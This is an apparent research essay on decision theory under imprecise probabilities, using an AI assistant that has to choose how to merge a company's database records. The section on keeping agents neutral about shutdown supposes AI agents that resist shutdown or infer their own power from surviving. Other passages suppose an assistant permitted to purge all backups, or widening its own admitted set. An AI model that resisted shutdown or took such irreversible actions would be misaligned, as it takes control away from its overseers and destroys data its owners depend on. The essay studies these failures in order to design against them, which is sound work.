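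Removing an unchosen action can change the choice under minimax regret, which picks the action whose largest shortfall from the best available one is smallest. With Merge, Split and Wait available, the largest shortfalls are 16, 16 and 9, so the rule picks Wait. Without Split, Merge's largest shortfall drops to 7 while Wait's is still 9, so the rule picks Merge.

**Path independence.** The six gambles on Troffaes's coin can be divided into two batches, one with gambles 1, 4 and 6 and the other with 2, 3 and 5. E-admissibility shortlists 1 and 4 from the first batch and 2 and 3 from the second. From those four it permits 1, 2 and 3, the same as from the full menu. Maximality also shortlists gamble 5 and ends with 1, 2, 3 and 5, which again matches its choice from the full menu. Both rules are path independent, which means an agent with thousands of options can work through them in batches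 without the division affecting the result. Path independence is equivalent to contraction consistency plus a condition that Sen called epsilon, under which new options cannot shrink the permitted set unless at least one of them enters it.

**Independence.** Bradley's example uses a fair die and a coin of unknown bias. If the die lands even, the person gets £6 on tails and nothing on heads, whatever they chose. If it lands odd, option c pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, while option d pays £2 on heads and £8 on tails. The choice matters only when the die lands odd, and then maximin favours d, whose minimum is £2 rather than £0. Averaged over the die, however, c pays £5 on heads and £3 on tails, while d pays £1 on heads and £7 on tails, so maximin favours c. E-admissibility and maximality permit both options whether or not the even rolls are included, because for any bias of the coin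 those rolls add the same amount to both options.

**Union consistency.** Both rules permit Wait when the only alternative is Merge and when the only alternative is Split. When all three are available, maximality still permits Wait but E-admissibility does not. Bradley counts this against E-admissibility because someone who would choose steak over fish and over chicken should be willing to choose steak from all three. The comparison is less persuasive when the two permissions have different grounds. They do here, because no single weight supports both.

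When the only options are Merge and Split, both rules permit either one. Adding Merge+ rules out Merge but not Split, which violates the all-or-nothing condition. Bradley doesn't consider this a fault, because he thinks the condition makes sense only if a single scale measures all the options. He borrows an example from the economist Robert Sugden, in which a faster racing car beats a more manoeuvrable one when only the two of them race, but loses to it when there is traffic on the track. Satisfying both all-or-nothing and contraction consistency amounts to choosing from the top of one complete ranking, so any rule that leaves options incomparable must violate one of the two conditions.

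### What pairwise preferences leave out

We can reconstruct maximality from choices between two options. If we know which options the agent would reject from each pair, we can take a longer menu and reject every option that loses to another on it. *Lexicographic choice functions* (2017) describes the resulting choice function as the most conservative coherent one that reflects the given pairwise choices, meaning that it rejects no more than they require.

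Even a complete record of an agent's choices between pairs of bets is not enough to determine what E-admissibility permits on a larger menu. Suppose one agent admits every probability of heads from 0.28 to 0.70, and another admits only the two endpoints. They agree about every pair of bets, yet on the full menu of six gambles, E-admissibility permits only the first agent to choose gamble 3.

Levi takes this as a reason to stop judging choices by pairs. *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* illustrates the point by distinguishing options that are second worst from options that are not. The database example contains a similar distinction. Whether a wrong guess loses 10 or 14, Wait ranks between Merge and Split under both readings, and both rules permit either action in every pair. Yet waiting is a poor compromise when a wrong guess loses 10 and a good one when it loses 14,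 and only E-admissibility gives different results in the two cases.

### What the axioms establish

A representation theorem gives the conditions under which an agent's choices look as if they came from a particular rule. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane gave axioms for set-valued choice in a 2010 paper on coherent choice functions. They call a choice function coherent if the permitted options are exactly those with the highest expected utility under some member of a fixed set, so coherence in their sense is the same as E-admissibility. Later authors use the word for weaker requirements that maximality can also meet. For example, in *Coherent Choice Functions, Desirability and Indifference*, Van Camp, De Cooman and colleagues drop an axiom about mixtures because maximality violates it. They also treat indifference as a separate judgement, which a set of permitted options does not reveal by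 itself.

De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, characterises both rules without assuming that the agent has a set of probabilities. He starts by interpreting the rejection of an option u from a menu as a conviction that at least one other option is better, by enough that the person would pay something to switch. The person need not know which option it is or how much they would pay.

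De Bock then adds a few principles about which gambles are worth having:

- Receiving nothing is not better than the status quo.
- A gamble that is certain to pay at least some positive amount is.
- Combining gambles worth having, in any positive amounts, gives another gamble worth having.
- A gamble that is strictly worth having is still worth having after some small enough fee.

The fee principle leads to the "Archimedean" condition in the title. De Bock proves that a choice function fits this interpretation exactly when a collection of lower previsions represents it. A lower prevision gives each gamble's lowest expected value over a set of probability distributions.

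Jansen and colleagues picture a committee of experts. Suppose there are several such committees, and an action is permissible if at least one of them cannot agree unanimously on a better alternative. This rule is E-admissibility if every committee has one member, and maximality, for a closed admitted set, if a single committee contains all the experts. De Bock's basic conditions also allow all the cases between these two.

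Adding mixing to the shared axioms gives E-admissibility, while adding binariness, the requirement that pairwise choices determine all the others, gives maximality. Adding both leaves only the maximisation of expected utility with a single probability distribution. De Bock also proves that the two rules agree on every finite menu only if the admitted set has a single member, though they can agree on a particular menu, such as Kikuti and colleagues' five actions. The theorems assume that payoffs are on a known utility scale, so they cover an assistant that is unsure about w but not one that is unsure how to compare a point under reading 1 with a point under reading 2.

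The choice between the two rules therefore depends mostly on whether mixing is compelling. In the database example, swapping Wait for Merge gains 11 under reading 1 and loses 9 under reading 2. Swapping Wait for Split loses 9 under reading 1 and gains 11 under reading 2. Added together, the two swaps gain 2 under either reading, so the combination is certainly worth having. If the assistant accepts mixing, it must accept that at least one of the swaps is worth having by itself, though mixing doesn't determine which, and so it must reject Wait.

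That inference is sound if there is a correct weight and the assistant doesn't know it, because either Merge or Split is better than Wait whatever w is. It is much less clear that the inference is sound if the company has never decided how much the two goals matter, because there may then be no fact about which swap is an improvement. Bradley rejects the axiom altogether. He asks why it should matter to a person choosing from a particular menu that an option would fail on a larger one. The axiom has a better defence than that question suggests, since it can follow from ignorance about a definite weight without anyone having to choose a mixture. But consistency doesn't require every agent with several hypotheses to accept it.

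### The case for complete preferences

Both rules assume that a rational agent can leave two options unranked. Many decision theorists instead hold that rational preferences are complete, so that of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. The best-known arguments for completeness are sequential ones such as money pumps, in which an agent with incomplete preferences makes a series of trades that ends in a loss. There is also a static argument, which needs only one choice.

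It relies on negative dominance, the principle that one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one possible outcome of the other. The database example violates this principle. Both rules forbid waiting when the only alternative is a fair coin toss between Merge and Split, because the toss is better than waiting at every weight, even though neither Merge nor Split is better than Wait at every weight.

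*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that the conflict is general. Given some natural constraints on incomplete preferences, negative dominance is incompatible with independence. With complete preferences, negative dominance reduces to a standard dominance condition that nearly everybody accepts.

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, derive a similar conflict for choices that affect several people. They replace this form of independence with a weak version of ex ante Pareto, according to which a gamble is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

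Ex ante Pareto and negative dominance can conflict. Suppose that the company has two offices with separate databases. Under plan A, a coin toss decides which office gets Merge, and the other gets Split. Under plan B, the toss decides whether both get Merge or both get Split, and each office gets a bonus of 0.1. Both plans give each office an even chance of either layout, but the bonus gives both offices better prospects under plan B, so ex ante Pareto implies that plan B is better. Plan A always produces one database of each kind, with a total value of 0. Under plan B, two merged databases are worth 40w − 19.8 in total, which is −15.8 at w = 0.1 and 16.2 at w = 0.9. Two split databases are worth 16.2 at w = 0.1 and −15.8 at w = 0.9. No outcome of plan B is better than any outcome of plan A at every weight, so negative dominance implies that plan B is not better. E-admissibility and maximality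 both agree with ex ante Pareto, because plan B has an expected value of 0.2 at every weight, compared with 0 for plan A.

An agent with a single weight never faces this conflict. If incompleteness forces us to give up one of two very plausible principles and completeness does not, we have a good reason to prefer completeness.

One reply is to keep negative dominance and weaken independence instead. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* sets out a consistent theory of incomplete preferences that does this. Someone who wants to keep either of the two rules cannot take this option, because both satisfy independence in full.

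They can instead reject negative dominance. At every admitted weight, some outcome of the coin toss is better than waiting, namely Merge at high weights and Split at low ones. Negative dominance requires a single outcome that is better than waiting at all of them, and an agent that takes each weight seriously has little reason to insist on that. This reply suits E-admissibility better than maximality. Maximality permits Wait on the original menu because no single action is better than it at every weight, so supporters of maximality have to explain why the same fact no longer justifies waiting once a coin is available.

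The static argument shows that incompleteness has a real drawback, but it does not give the agent a way to fill the gaps. The assistant would still have to choose one w between 0.1 and 0.9 without evidence for it. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues instead that rationality requires only that preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, so they need not be complete or transitive.

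### Whether the rules recommend themselves

Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, test decision theories by applying them to the choice of how to choose. Suppose a person does not know which menu of options they will face and must adopt in advance a picking strategy, which names one option from each possible menu. Pettigrew (2025), in *Choosing from a point of view*, calls a theory strongly self-undermining if it rejects every strategy that complies with it, and weakly self-undermining if it rejects some of them.

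The database example can show both kinds of failure. Suppose the assistant has an equal chance of facing a choice between Merge and Wait or a choice between Split and Wait. Always waiting is worth −1. Always acting, which means merging in one case and splitting in the other, averages 0 whatever w is. Maximin recommends waiting in either case, because −1 is better than the lowest value of acting, −8. But when applied to strategies, it recommends always acting, whose lowest value is 0. Maximin is therefore strongly self-undermining here. Pettigrew and colleagues reach the same conclusion about maximin with a version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn, a puzzle about betting on unknown proportions of coloured balls.

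E-admissibility and maximality permit waiting in either case, but they reject always waiting as a strategy, since always acting is better at every weight. They still permit other strategies that comply with them. Always acting is best if w is between 0.45 and 0.55, merging when possible and otherwise waiting is best at higher weights, and splitting when possible and otherwise waiting is best at lower ones. Both rules are therefore only weakly self-undermining in this example.

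Pettigrew and colleagues prove a general version for E-admissibility. If the agent is sure that the menu it will face is independent of the state of the world, the rule permits a strategy exactly when a single admitted probability makes the strategy's pick best on every menu that has some chance of coming up. Maximality can permit more strategies. For example, if the menu with Split had a 90% chance of coming up, no strategy would be better at every w than always waiting, so maximality would again permit always waiting. But when the agent has precise probabilities over a wide enough range of menus, maximality also permits only strategies that follow a single probability.

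The blog post *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* considers menus of three options with randomly drawn payoffs. There are two states, and the probability of the first is between 0.3 and 0.4. Under every probability in that range, an agent that picks at random from the E-admissible or maximal options is expected to do worse than one that maximises expected utility with a probability of 0.35.

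Pettigrew's later example about bets on a tennis match shows why. A bet pays £10 if a player wins, and its price is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £10. If the probability of a win lies between 0.1 and 0.9, both rules permit accepting or declining the bet at any price from £1 to £9. Someone who tosses a coin in that range buys half of the bets, at an average price of £5. Someone who uses the midpoint, 0.5, also buys half, but only those priced below £5, at an average price of £3. Using the midpoint therefore saves an average of £2 on 40% of all offers, or 80 pence per offer, whatever the true probability is.

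An agent that follows either rule therefore has a reason to choose one admitted probability and stick to it. Pettigrew and colleagues ask how this differs from the view that people should have precise probabilities but may choose among several. They answer that the agent's attitudes can differ even if its picks do not, because it regards some options as incomparable, which a person with one precise probability never does. They also acknowledge that one might doubt the value of coordinating picks across menus when only one menu will ever come up. That doubt has some force for a person making a single decision, but much less for a company that installs the same assistant in a thousand offices, where all the menus do come up and uncoordinated picks cause real losses.

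## Whether permitted choices add up over time

Uncoordinated picks can also leave a single agent worse off when it makes several choices in a row. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes an agent that cares only about money and knows it will be offered two bets in quick succession on the same proposition, H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The agent learns nothing about H between the offers, and p, its probability for H, can be anything from 0.1 to 0.8.

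| Plan | Expected value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A only | 15 − 25p | −5 | 12.5 |
| Take B only | 25p − 10 | −7.5 | 10 |
| Take both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A person with a precise probability p takes A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4, and so always takes at least one bet. E-admissibility and maximality permit the agent to refuse A, because refusing is better at p = 0.8, and to refuse B, because refusing is better at p = 0.1. An agent that applies either rule to one offer at a time may therefore refuse both bets and get nothing, when taking both would have guaranteed $5.

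The assistant has the same problem if it must choose between Merge and Wait in one office and then between Split and Wait in another. Both rules permit it to wait each time, but waiting twice is worth −2, whereas merging and then splitting is worth 0.

Elga argues that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both bets, and that no acceptable rule for imprecise probabilities can explain why. He concludes that perfect rationality requires precise probabilities.

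### A money pump

Elga's agent misses a gain, whereas a money pump leaves an agent with a loss through a series of trades, none of which it objected to. Suppose the assistant has scheduled Merge+, the version of Merge with a bonus of 0.1. The rules permit it to switch to Split, which is better at low weights, and then from Split to plain Merge, which is better at high ones. It is then 0.1 worse off than at the start, whatever w is. More rounds can take it to worse and worse versions of Merge. The rules keep permitting the switches until the latest version is 16 worse than plain Merge, a large loss when a correct merge is worth only 10.

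*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses such arguments to defend the axioms of expected utility theory, and counts the one for completeness among the compelling ones. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* instead treats the pump against incomplete preferences as less serious than the one against intransitive preferences. Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X has a reason to pay for every trade in the cycle, whereas the assistant merely lacks a decisive reason to refuse.

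The same paper argues that incomplete preferences lead to intransitive ones if the agent also accepts the Never Worse Principle, which says that an agent must not disprefer an option that never turns out worse than its rival. E-admissibility and maximality avoid intransitivity by violating this principle. In the earlier example with two offices, both rules preferred plan B for its bonus, even though plan A never counted as worse, because for each way the coin could land, it did at least as well as plan B at some weight. Being better at every weight is a transitive relation, so the assistant is exposed only to the milder pump.

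A simple way to stop the pump is to keep the current option unless another is better at every admitted weight. The assistant would then never give up Merge+. But this policy does not help Elga's agent, who starts with no bet. Neither bet is better than no bet at every p, so the agent refuses both. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, adds that some menus have no obvious status quo.

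### Accepting the loss or remembering earlier choices

Levi accepted that a rational agent may refuse both bets. Elga reports that Levi saw no obligation to optimise with the same probability in two separate decisions. Seidenfeld mentions hearing that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would turn down both sides of a bet at generous odds, and adds that cowards may be rational. Elga admits having no further argument against this position and asks readers to imagine the case vividly.

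The dispute matters less for an assistant than for a person. Even if refusing both bets is rational, it leaves the assistant's owner with $5 less than accepting both would, whatever the value of p, and the owner would want a different assistant.

One way to prevent the loss is to let each choice narrow the range of probabilities. An agent that refuses A would drop every p below 0.6, and would then accept B. Elga objects that the agent would change its mind without evidence. Someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would have to become confident of rain after putting on the poncho.

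That objection is good when the range concerns a fact. It is weaker when w is the relative importance of two goals that the company has never weighed against each other, since people often settle such questions by choosing. But the question is the company's to settle, and an assistant that narrowed w because of its own first guess would be deciding for the company.

The agent could instead keep its probabilities unchanged and, when it refuses A, plan to accept B. Elga objects using the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one case she has refused A and is now considering B, and in the other she was never offered A. Her options have the same monetary consequences in both cases, so it is hard to see why rationality should let her refuse B in the second case but not the first. Elga raises the same objection to a rule that judges sequences of actions without requiring the agent to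 keep its plans.

Thornley answers that it hardly matters to someone designing an agent whether keeping to a plan is rational in this sense. Making a plan and sticking to it, which philosophers call resolute choice, is clearly possible, and if developers can train an agent to do it, the agent will not fall for the pump. This seems right, though it makes the agent's good behaviour depend on its memory and training.

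### Judging whole plans

A plan specifies what the agent will do at every point it might reach. E-admissibility permits three of the four plans for Elga's bets, because each is best for some values of p. Taking only A is best when p is at most 0.4, taking both is best between 0.4 and 0.6, and taking only B is best when p is at least 0.6. Maximality permits the same three, so neither rule permits refusing both bets. In the money pump, both rules exclude the plan that ends with plain Merge, because Merge+ is better at every weight.

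Looking at whole plans also reduces the disagreement between the two rules. With a single database, maximality permits Wait and E-admissibility doesn't. Suppose instead that there are many databases, the same w applies to all of them, and Merge, Split and Wait are available for each. Replacing two waits with one Merge and one Split improves any plan, because the pair is worth 0 instead of −2 at every weight. Maximality therefore permits the assistant to wait at most once, whether it handles two databases or a thousand. Varying the action from one database to the next has the same effect as the coin toss, and the assistant can do this even if the company forbids it to randomise.

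If one reading is correct for every office, this substitution is certain to get one of the two databases wrong. As with a single database, the result depends on the payoffs. If a wrong guess lost 14, a Merge and a Split would together be worth −4, and waiting twice would be better.

Neither rule forbids the next step of a plan that it permitted at the start. An E-admissible plan is best under some admitted hypothesis. The rest of the plan is still best under that hypothesis, suitably updated, at every later point the agent might reach, because a better continuation would have made a better plan. Under maximality, the same holds because if some alternative continuation were better under every hypothesis, the original plan would not have been maximal. The difficulty is that at later points both rules also permit steps that belong to no permissible plan, such as refusing B after refusing A.

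### Maximin and unwanted information

Maximin does better than either rule on Elga's bets, if the agent can predict its own choices. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, reasons backwards from the second offer. If the agent has taken A, taking B as well guarantees 5, while refusing it could be worth as little as −5, so the agent takes B. If it has refused A, taking B could be worth −7.5, so it refuses B too. The first decision is therefore between taking both bets and taking neither, and maximin favours taking both. Elga originally listed maximin among the rules that fail, but withdrew the claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012).

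An agent using E-admissibility or maximality cannot reason this way, because both rules permit either answer to the second offer, whatever the first choice was. Mahtani thinks an agent using maximin shouldn't reason this way either, because people with imprecise probabilities tend to have unstable betting behaviour. Someone whose probability of rain lies between 0.1 and 0.8 might pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, then refuse the same ticket at 50 cents five minutes later, with no change in evidence. Such a person can't predict what they will do about bet B. This argument is persuasive about people, but a designer can fix an assistant's rule for breaking ties and let the assistant use that rule when looking ahead.

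Maximin has a different problem, which is that it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. Elga credits Seidenfeld with showing this first, in a 2004 paper comparing maximin with E-admissibility. Here is a small decision tree in which maximin requires such a payment.

The assistant may take a bet on a fair coin unrelated to the company's wishes. The bet wins 10 on heads and loses 5 on tails, so its expected value is 2.5. Before deciding, the assistant can look at a free clue, or pay 2 to decide without seeing it. The clue is "match" if the coin landed heads and reading 1 is right, or if it landed tails and reading 2 is right, and "no match" otherwise. Each clue has a probability of one half, whatever w is.

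After "match", the probability of heads is w, which may be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The bet is now worth 15w − 5, which can be as low as −3.5, so an agent using maximin declines it. After "no match", the probability of heads is 1 − w, which has the same range, so the agent declines in that case too. Either answer turns a precise probability into a wide range, an effect statisticians call dilation.

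| Plan | Expected value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 2, then bet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Look, then bet whatever the clue | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Look, then bet only on "match" | 7.5w − 2.5 | −1.75 | 4.25 |
| Look, then bet only on "no match" | 5 − 7.5w | −1.75 | 4.25 |
| Look, then decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best whole plan under maximin is to look at the clue and then bet regardless of what it shows. But the assistant knows that once it has looked, it will follow maximin and decline the bet, so looking is worth 0. Paying 2 to stay ignorant is worth 0.5, so the assistant pays.

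E-admissibility never requires an assistant to pay to avoid a free clue, because under any admitted hypothesis, looking at the clue and ignoring it is worth as much as deciding without it. In this example, the rule permits all three plans in which the assistant looks and then bets after at least one of the clues, and it still permits betting after either clue. Maximality never requires paying to avoid the clue either. But an assistant that applies either rule afresh after seeing the clue may also decline the bet whichever clue it sees, and if it expects to do so, it too has a reason to pay to avoid the clue. The argument therefore favours the two rules over maximin only for agents that stick to their plans.

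### Petersen's theorems

Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents whose preferences leave some options incomparable end up playing dominated strategies, meaning that some other strategy would certainly have served them better.

Sami Petersen, whose work Thornley cites in reply, proves that this need not happen. Petersen's rule starts from Richard Bradley's strong maximality, which first removes every option that is worse than another, then every option that is exactly as good as one already removed. When preferences come from an admitted set, the second step removes nothing more, because an option that is better than another at every weight in it is also better than that other option's equals.

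Petersen has the agent remember which plans it ruled out earlier. Among the plans that are permissible now, the agent drops those it had ruled out, unless it had ruled out all of them. At the start of the money pump, the assistant rules out ending with Merge because Merge+ is available. After it switches to Split, Merge+ is no longer available, and Split and Merge are incomparable. The assistant keeps Split because it had earlier permitted Split and ruled out Merge.

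The theorems cover agents that follow this rule in different ways:

- An agent that looks ahead afresh at each point, and knows what each choice leads to, always ends with an outcome that was permissible at the start.
- The same holds when the outcomes are uncertain, provided the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
- An agent that reasons backwards from its last choice doesn't need that proviso. Strong maximality without the memory is not enough for such an agent.

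If an agent knows the outcomes of its choices and its preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, those preferences never force it into a sure loss, even if it has no foresight or memory. The proofs assume finitely many plans, stable preferences and precise probabilities, so all the incompleteness is in the agent's values. They therefore apply most directly to a company that has never decided how much its two goals matter.

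### Trammelling

An agent that avoids the money pump by remembering its past may come to behave as if its preferences were complete. After giving up Merge+ for Split, the assistant will always refuse plain Merge, even though it regards Merge and Split as incomparable. This is called trammelling, and it would defeat the purpose of any design that relies on gaps in the agent's preferences.

Petersen replies that when the agent can foresee its options, those it found incomparable remain so. The assistant could have kept Merge+ or moved to Split, and it still regards the two as incomparable. Petersen compares the assistant to a hungry and thirsty mule standing between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary.

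Critics answer that this only moves the trammelling to the first step. If the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts like an agent with complete preferences, it makes little difference that it could have picked another. They also point out that a gap between two options does not stop an agent from switching between them. Suppose the assistant has scheduled Merge and foresees that it can switch to Split and from there to Merge+. That rules out staying with Merge, so the assistant must switch to Split, even though its values don't rank Split above Merge.

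The critics are largely right about agents that apply E-admissibility or maximality to long plans. Suppose the assistant looks after seven databases to which the same w applies, and Split is unavailable. Merging the records in each is worth 20w − c more than waiting, where c is 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 or 16 depending on how hard a mistake would be to undo. Merging and waiting are both permitted for each database considered alone, because merging is always worse at w = 0.1 and always better at w = 0.9. There are therefore 128 combinations of individually permitted choices.

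But if the assistant merges where c is 16 and waits where c is 4, it could gain 12 at every weight by doing the reverse. Both rules therefore permit only the eight plans that merge up to some cut-off in c and wait above it. An observer could use the cut-off to work out, usually to within 0.1, a w that explains everything the assistant does. More databases with intermediate values of c would narrow the estimate.

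The assistant might still choose a different cut-off if the company restarted it, which an agent with one settled weight would not do. Whether that difference is worth anything depends on why the designer wanted the gaps. The assistant has avoided claiming to know w, which may have been the aim, but it has failed if the designer wanted it to have no consistent leaning between households and individuals.

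Petersen also considers agents that don't foresee all their options. Suppose the assistant chooses Split over Merge+, expecting no further choices, and then unexpectedly gets a chance to switch to plain Merge. It must refuse, or it will end up with something worse than the Merge+ it gave up. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling but proves a limit on it. If the options fall into classes such that any two in the same class are comparable and any two in different classes are not, the best options of the different classes always remain permissible relative to one another.

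That condition fails for the two rules in the database example. Merge and Split are incomparable, but Merge with a bonus of 17 is comparable with Merge and better than Split at every admitted weight. The options therefore don't fall into separate classes, and the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem suits cases where no improvement to one option makes it comparable with the other, as in Thornley's proposal.

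### Keeping agents neutral about shutdown

Thornley wants artificial agents never to resist shutdown, even if training has given them the wrong goals. An agent can usually achieve more of almost any goal by staying in operation. Two theorems, one by Nate Soares and colleagues and one by Thornley, show that complete preferences make resistance to shutdown hard to avoid. If an agent with complete preferences has no preference between a short life and a long one, any small improvement to the long one gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and any small improvement to the short one gives it a reason to seek shutdown.

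Thornley therefore proposes agents with preferences only between lives of the same length. The agent may prefer a long life with more paperclips to an equally long one with fewer, but no number of paperclips makes it prefer a long life to a short one. Thornley treats a preference as a pattern of behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. Developers can train agents to choose randomly between lives of different lengths by lowering the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. Thornley and colleagues found that this method worked well in simple agents.

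Random choice between resisting and allowing shutdown would be no use. But a competent agent is never certain how long it will run, so it really chooses between probability distributions over lengths. In Thornley's example, the agent's goal is to make paperclips:

| Action | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Probability of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
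| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the actions separately for each of the two possible shutdown times, and it allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip in each case. Each shutdown time corresponds to a hypothesis under maximality, and the agent ignores how its actions change the probabilities of the shutdown times.

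This neutrality requires more than incomparability. Suppose a coin toss will choose between Merge and Split, and the assistant can pay 0.1 to raise the chance of Merge from 50% to 90%. At w = 0.9, paying has an expected value of 6.3, compared with 0 for the fair toss, so both E-admissibility and maximality permit it. Thornley needs the further condition that an agent with no preference between several outcomes will not pay to shift probability among them. The supporting example is a customer at an ice cream shop who has no preference between the flavours on a wheel, and so won't bribe the seller to bias the spin. The condition is plausible for ice cream, but an agent whose preference gaps came from a set of admitted weights would have no reason to obey it.

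An agent that noticed it could lose through a series of trades, known as a money pump, might fill the gaps in its preferences as a precaution, and could then come to prefer longer lives. Thornley relies on resolute choice to remove that motive. Petersen's theorems support this by showing that an agent can avoid such losses without filling the gaps.

Trammelling is less of a threat here than it first appears. In its full form, Thornley's proposal has the agent add up the expected utility an action has for each possible length of life, without giving more weight to likelier lengths. This ranks all the choices the agent faces in practice, so Thornley describes its preferences as complete once it is in use. A ranking that favours long lives over short ones would be dangerous, but an agent could have complete preferences without favouring long lives.

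The proposal can also fail if an agent takes its survival after resisting as evidence that it is powerful. If the agent then expects resisting to yield 10 paperclips under late shutdown instead of 2, the total for resisting is 10, against 4 for allowing shutdown, so it resists. Thornley replies that surviving after very little resistance would be even better evidence of power, so such an agent would resist only feebly. In the worked example, it raises its chance of late shutdown from 10% to just 10.01%. The reply is ingenious, but it depends on how the agent interprets unlikely events, which developers would find difficult to check.

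### What a designer has to add

A designer who uses either rule in an agent that acts many times has to decide which choices belong to the same plan. If the assistant treats each database as a separate problem, it can lose in the ways described above. If it treats everything it will ever do as one plan, the number of plans quickly becomes unmanageable, since thirty yes-or-no decisions already give more than a billion.

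The assistant could keep a log of what it has chosen and what it gave up, and check it before each new choice. The log has to include refusals, because an assistant that records only its actions would have no record of refusing bet A and might then refuse bet B. A log also comes too late for copies of the assistant that work in different offices at the same time, because each copy may permissibly wait before it can learn that the other has waited too.

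As the results on picking strategies suggested, a designer can avoid both problems by giving every copy the same admitted weight. The assistant then makes each choice separately by maximising expected value, and as long as the choices don't affect one another, the whole plan is E-admissible. The assistant should start from this weight and update it as it learns. For example, if it starts with a weight of 0.5 on reading 1 and finds an email that is twice as likely under reading 1 as under reading 2, it should raise that weight to 2/3.

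Someone still has to pick the weight, and the evidence about the company's wishes doesn't determine it, just as it didn't determine α. Following a single weight also doesn't make the assistant cautious, since with the original payoffs an assistant that does so never waits.

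## Who decides which hypotheses are admitted

A designer who replaces the Hurwicz rule with E-admissibility or maximality no longer has to choose α. But somebody still has to set the limits of the admitted set, and this may just move the old choice there. In the database example, w ran from 0.1 to 0.9 because neither reading seemed close to certain, but nothing in the company's request justifies a lower limit of 0.1 rather than 0.2 or 0.4.

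We can see how much depends on that limit by holding the upper one at 0.9 and lowering the other step by step.

| Lower limit of w | E-admissibility | Maximality | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Merge | Merge | Merge |
| 0.5 | Merge, Split | Merge, Split | Merge |
| 0.45 | Merge, Split | Merge, Split, Wait | Merge or Wait (tie) |
| 0.1 | Merge, Split | Merge, Split, Wait | Wait |

As long as the lower limit is above 0.5, Merge beats both rivals at every admitted weight. At 0.5 Merge and Split tie, so both rules permit Split. At 0.45 Merge is worth −1, the same as Wait, and maximality starts to permit Wait. Maximin compares actions by their lowest values, so it selects Wait when the limit is below 0.45.

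A small change in the lower limit can therefore change which actions are permissible. Moving it from 0.51 to 0.49 permits the assistant to split the records, even though Split is ahead of Merge by only 0.4 at w = 0.49 and is behind by 16 at w = 0.9.

But the edge works in a different direction from α. A higher α makes an agent more cautious, and so does a wider range of weights if the agent uses maximin. The Hurwicz rule with α = 0.75 also switches from Merge to Wait, at a lower limit of 0.3. Under E-admissibility and maximality, a wider range can add permissible actions but never remove them. If a designer admits a few extra hypotheses to be on the safe side, an assistant using maximin waits, while one using E-admissibility has more permissible ways to rewrite the database.

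### A catastrophic action that both rules permit

Suppose the assistant has a fourth option, Purge, which merges the records and then deletes the originals and all the backups. Purge is worth 11 under reading 1, slightly more than Merge, because it frees some storage. Under reading 2 it is worth −1,000, because the company can never recover what it lost. Its expected value is 1,011w − 1,000.

If w is at most 0.9, Purge is worth −90.1 at best, and both rules exclude it. If w may reach 1, Purge is the best action at that weight, so it is E-admissible and therefore maximal. It beats Merge only when w is above 990/991, or about 0.999. Whether the assistant may destroy the records thus depends on whether its range for w ends at 0.998 or at 1, and an email or a meeting probably could not settle that.

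The Hurwicz rule rejects Purge at almost any degree of pessimism. With w between 0.1 and 1, it selects Purge only if α is below about 0.0011. A designer who adopted E-admissibility to avoid choosing α would have been safer using the Hurwicz rule with almost any α.

If the assistant keeps the two readings separate, Purge, like Merge earlier, stays E-admissible no matter how large its loss is under reading 2. The designer can't fix this by dropping reading 1, because that may well be what the company meant.

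Anyone who can add a hypothesis to the admitted set can make the best action under that hypothesis permissible, so an assistant that maintained its own set could permit itself almost anything. The problem grows with the agent's power, because the more actions an agent can choose from, the more likely it is that an extreme one comes out slightly ahead under one of the hypotheses.

A narrow set is also dangerous. If the lower limit is 0.6 and the company in fact wanted one record per person, both rules require the assistant to merge, which is the worst of the three original actions. Under maximin, a designer can guard against this by erring towards a wide set, though the assistant will then sometimes wait needlessly. Under the set-valued rules, a wide set is unsafe too, because it can permit actions like Purge unless a further rule for choosing within the permitted set screens them out.

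### Charity and the far future

The best-known case of a very wide admitted set concerns charity. Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for critically ill children. An average wish costs about $7,500. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, put the cost of saving a young child's life with nets at about $4,500. Most people who want to do as much good as possible would think the Against Malaria Foundation is the obvious choice.

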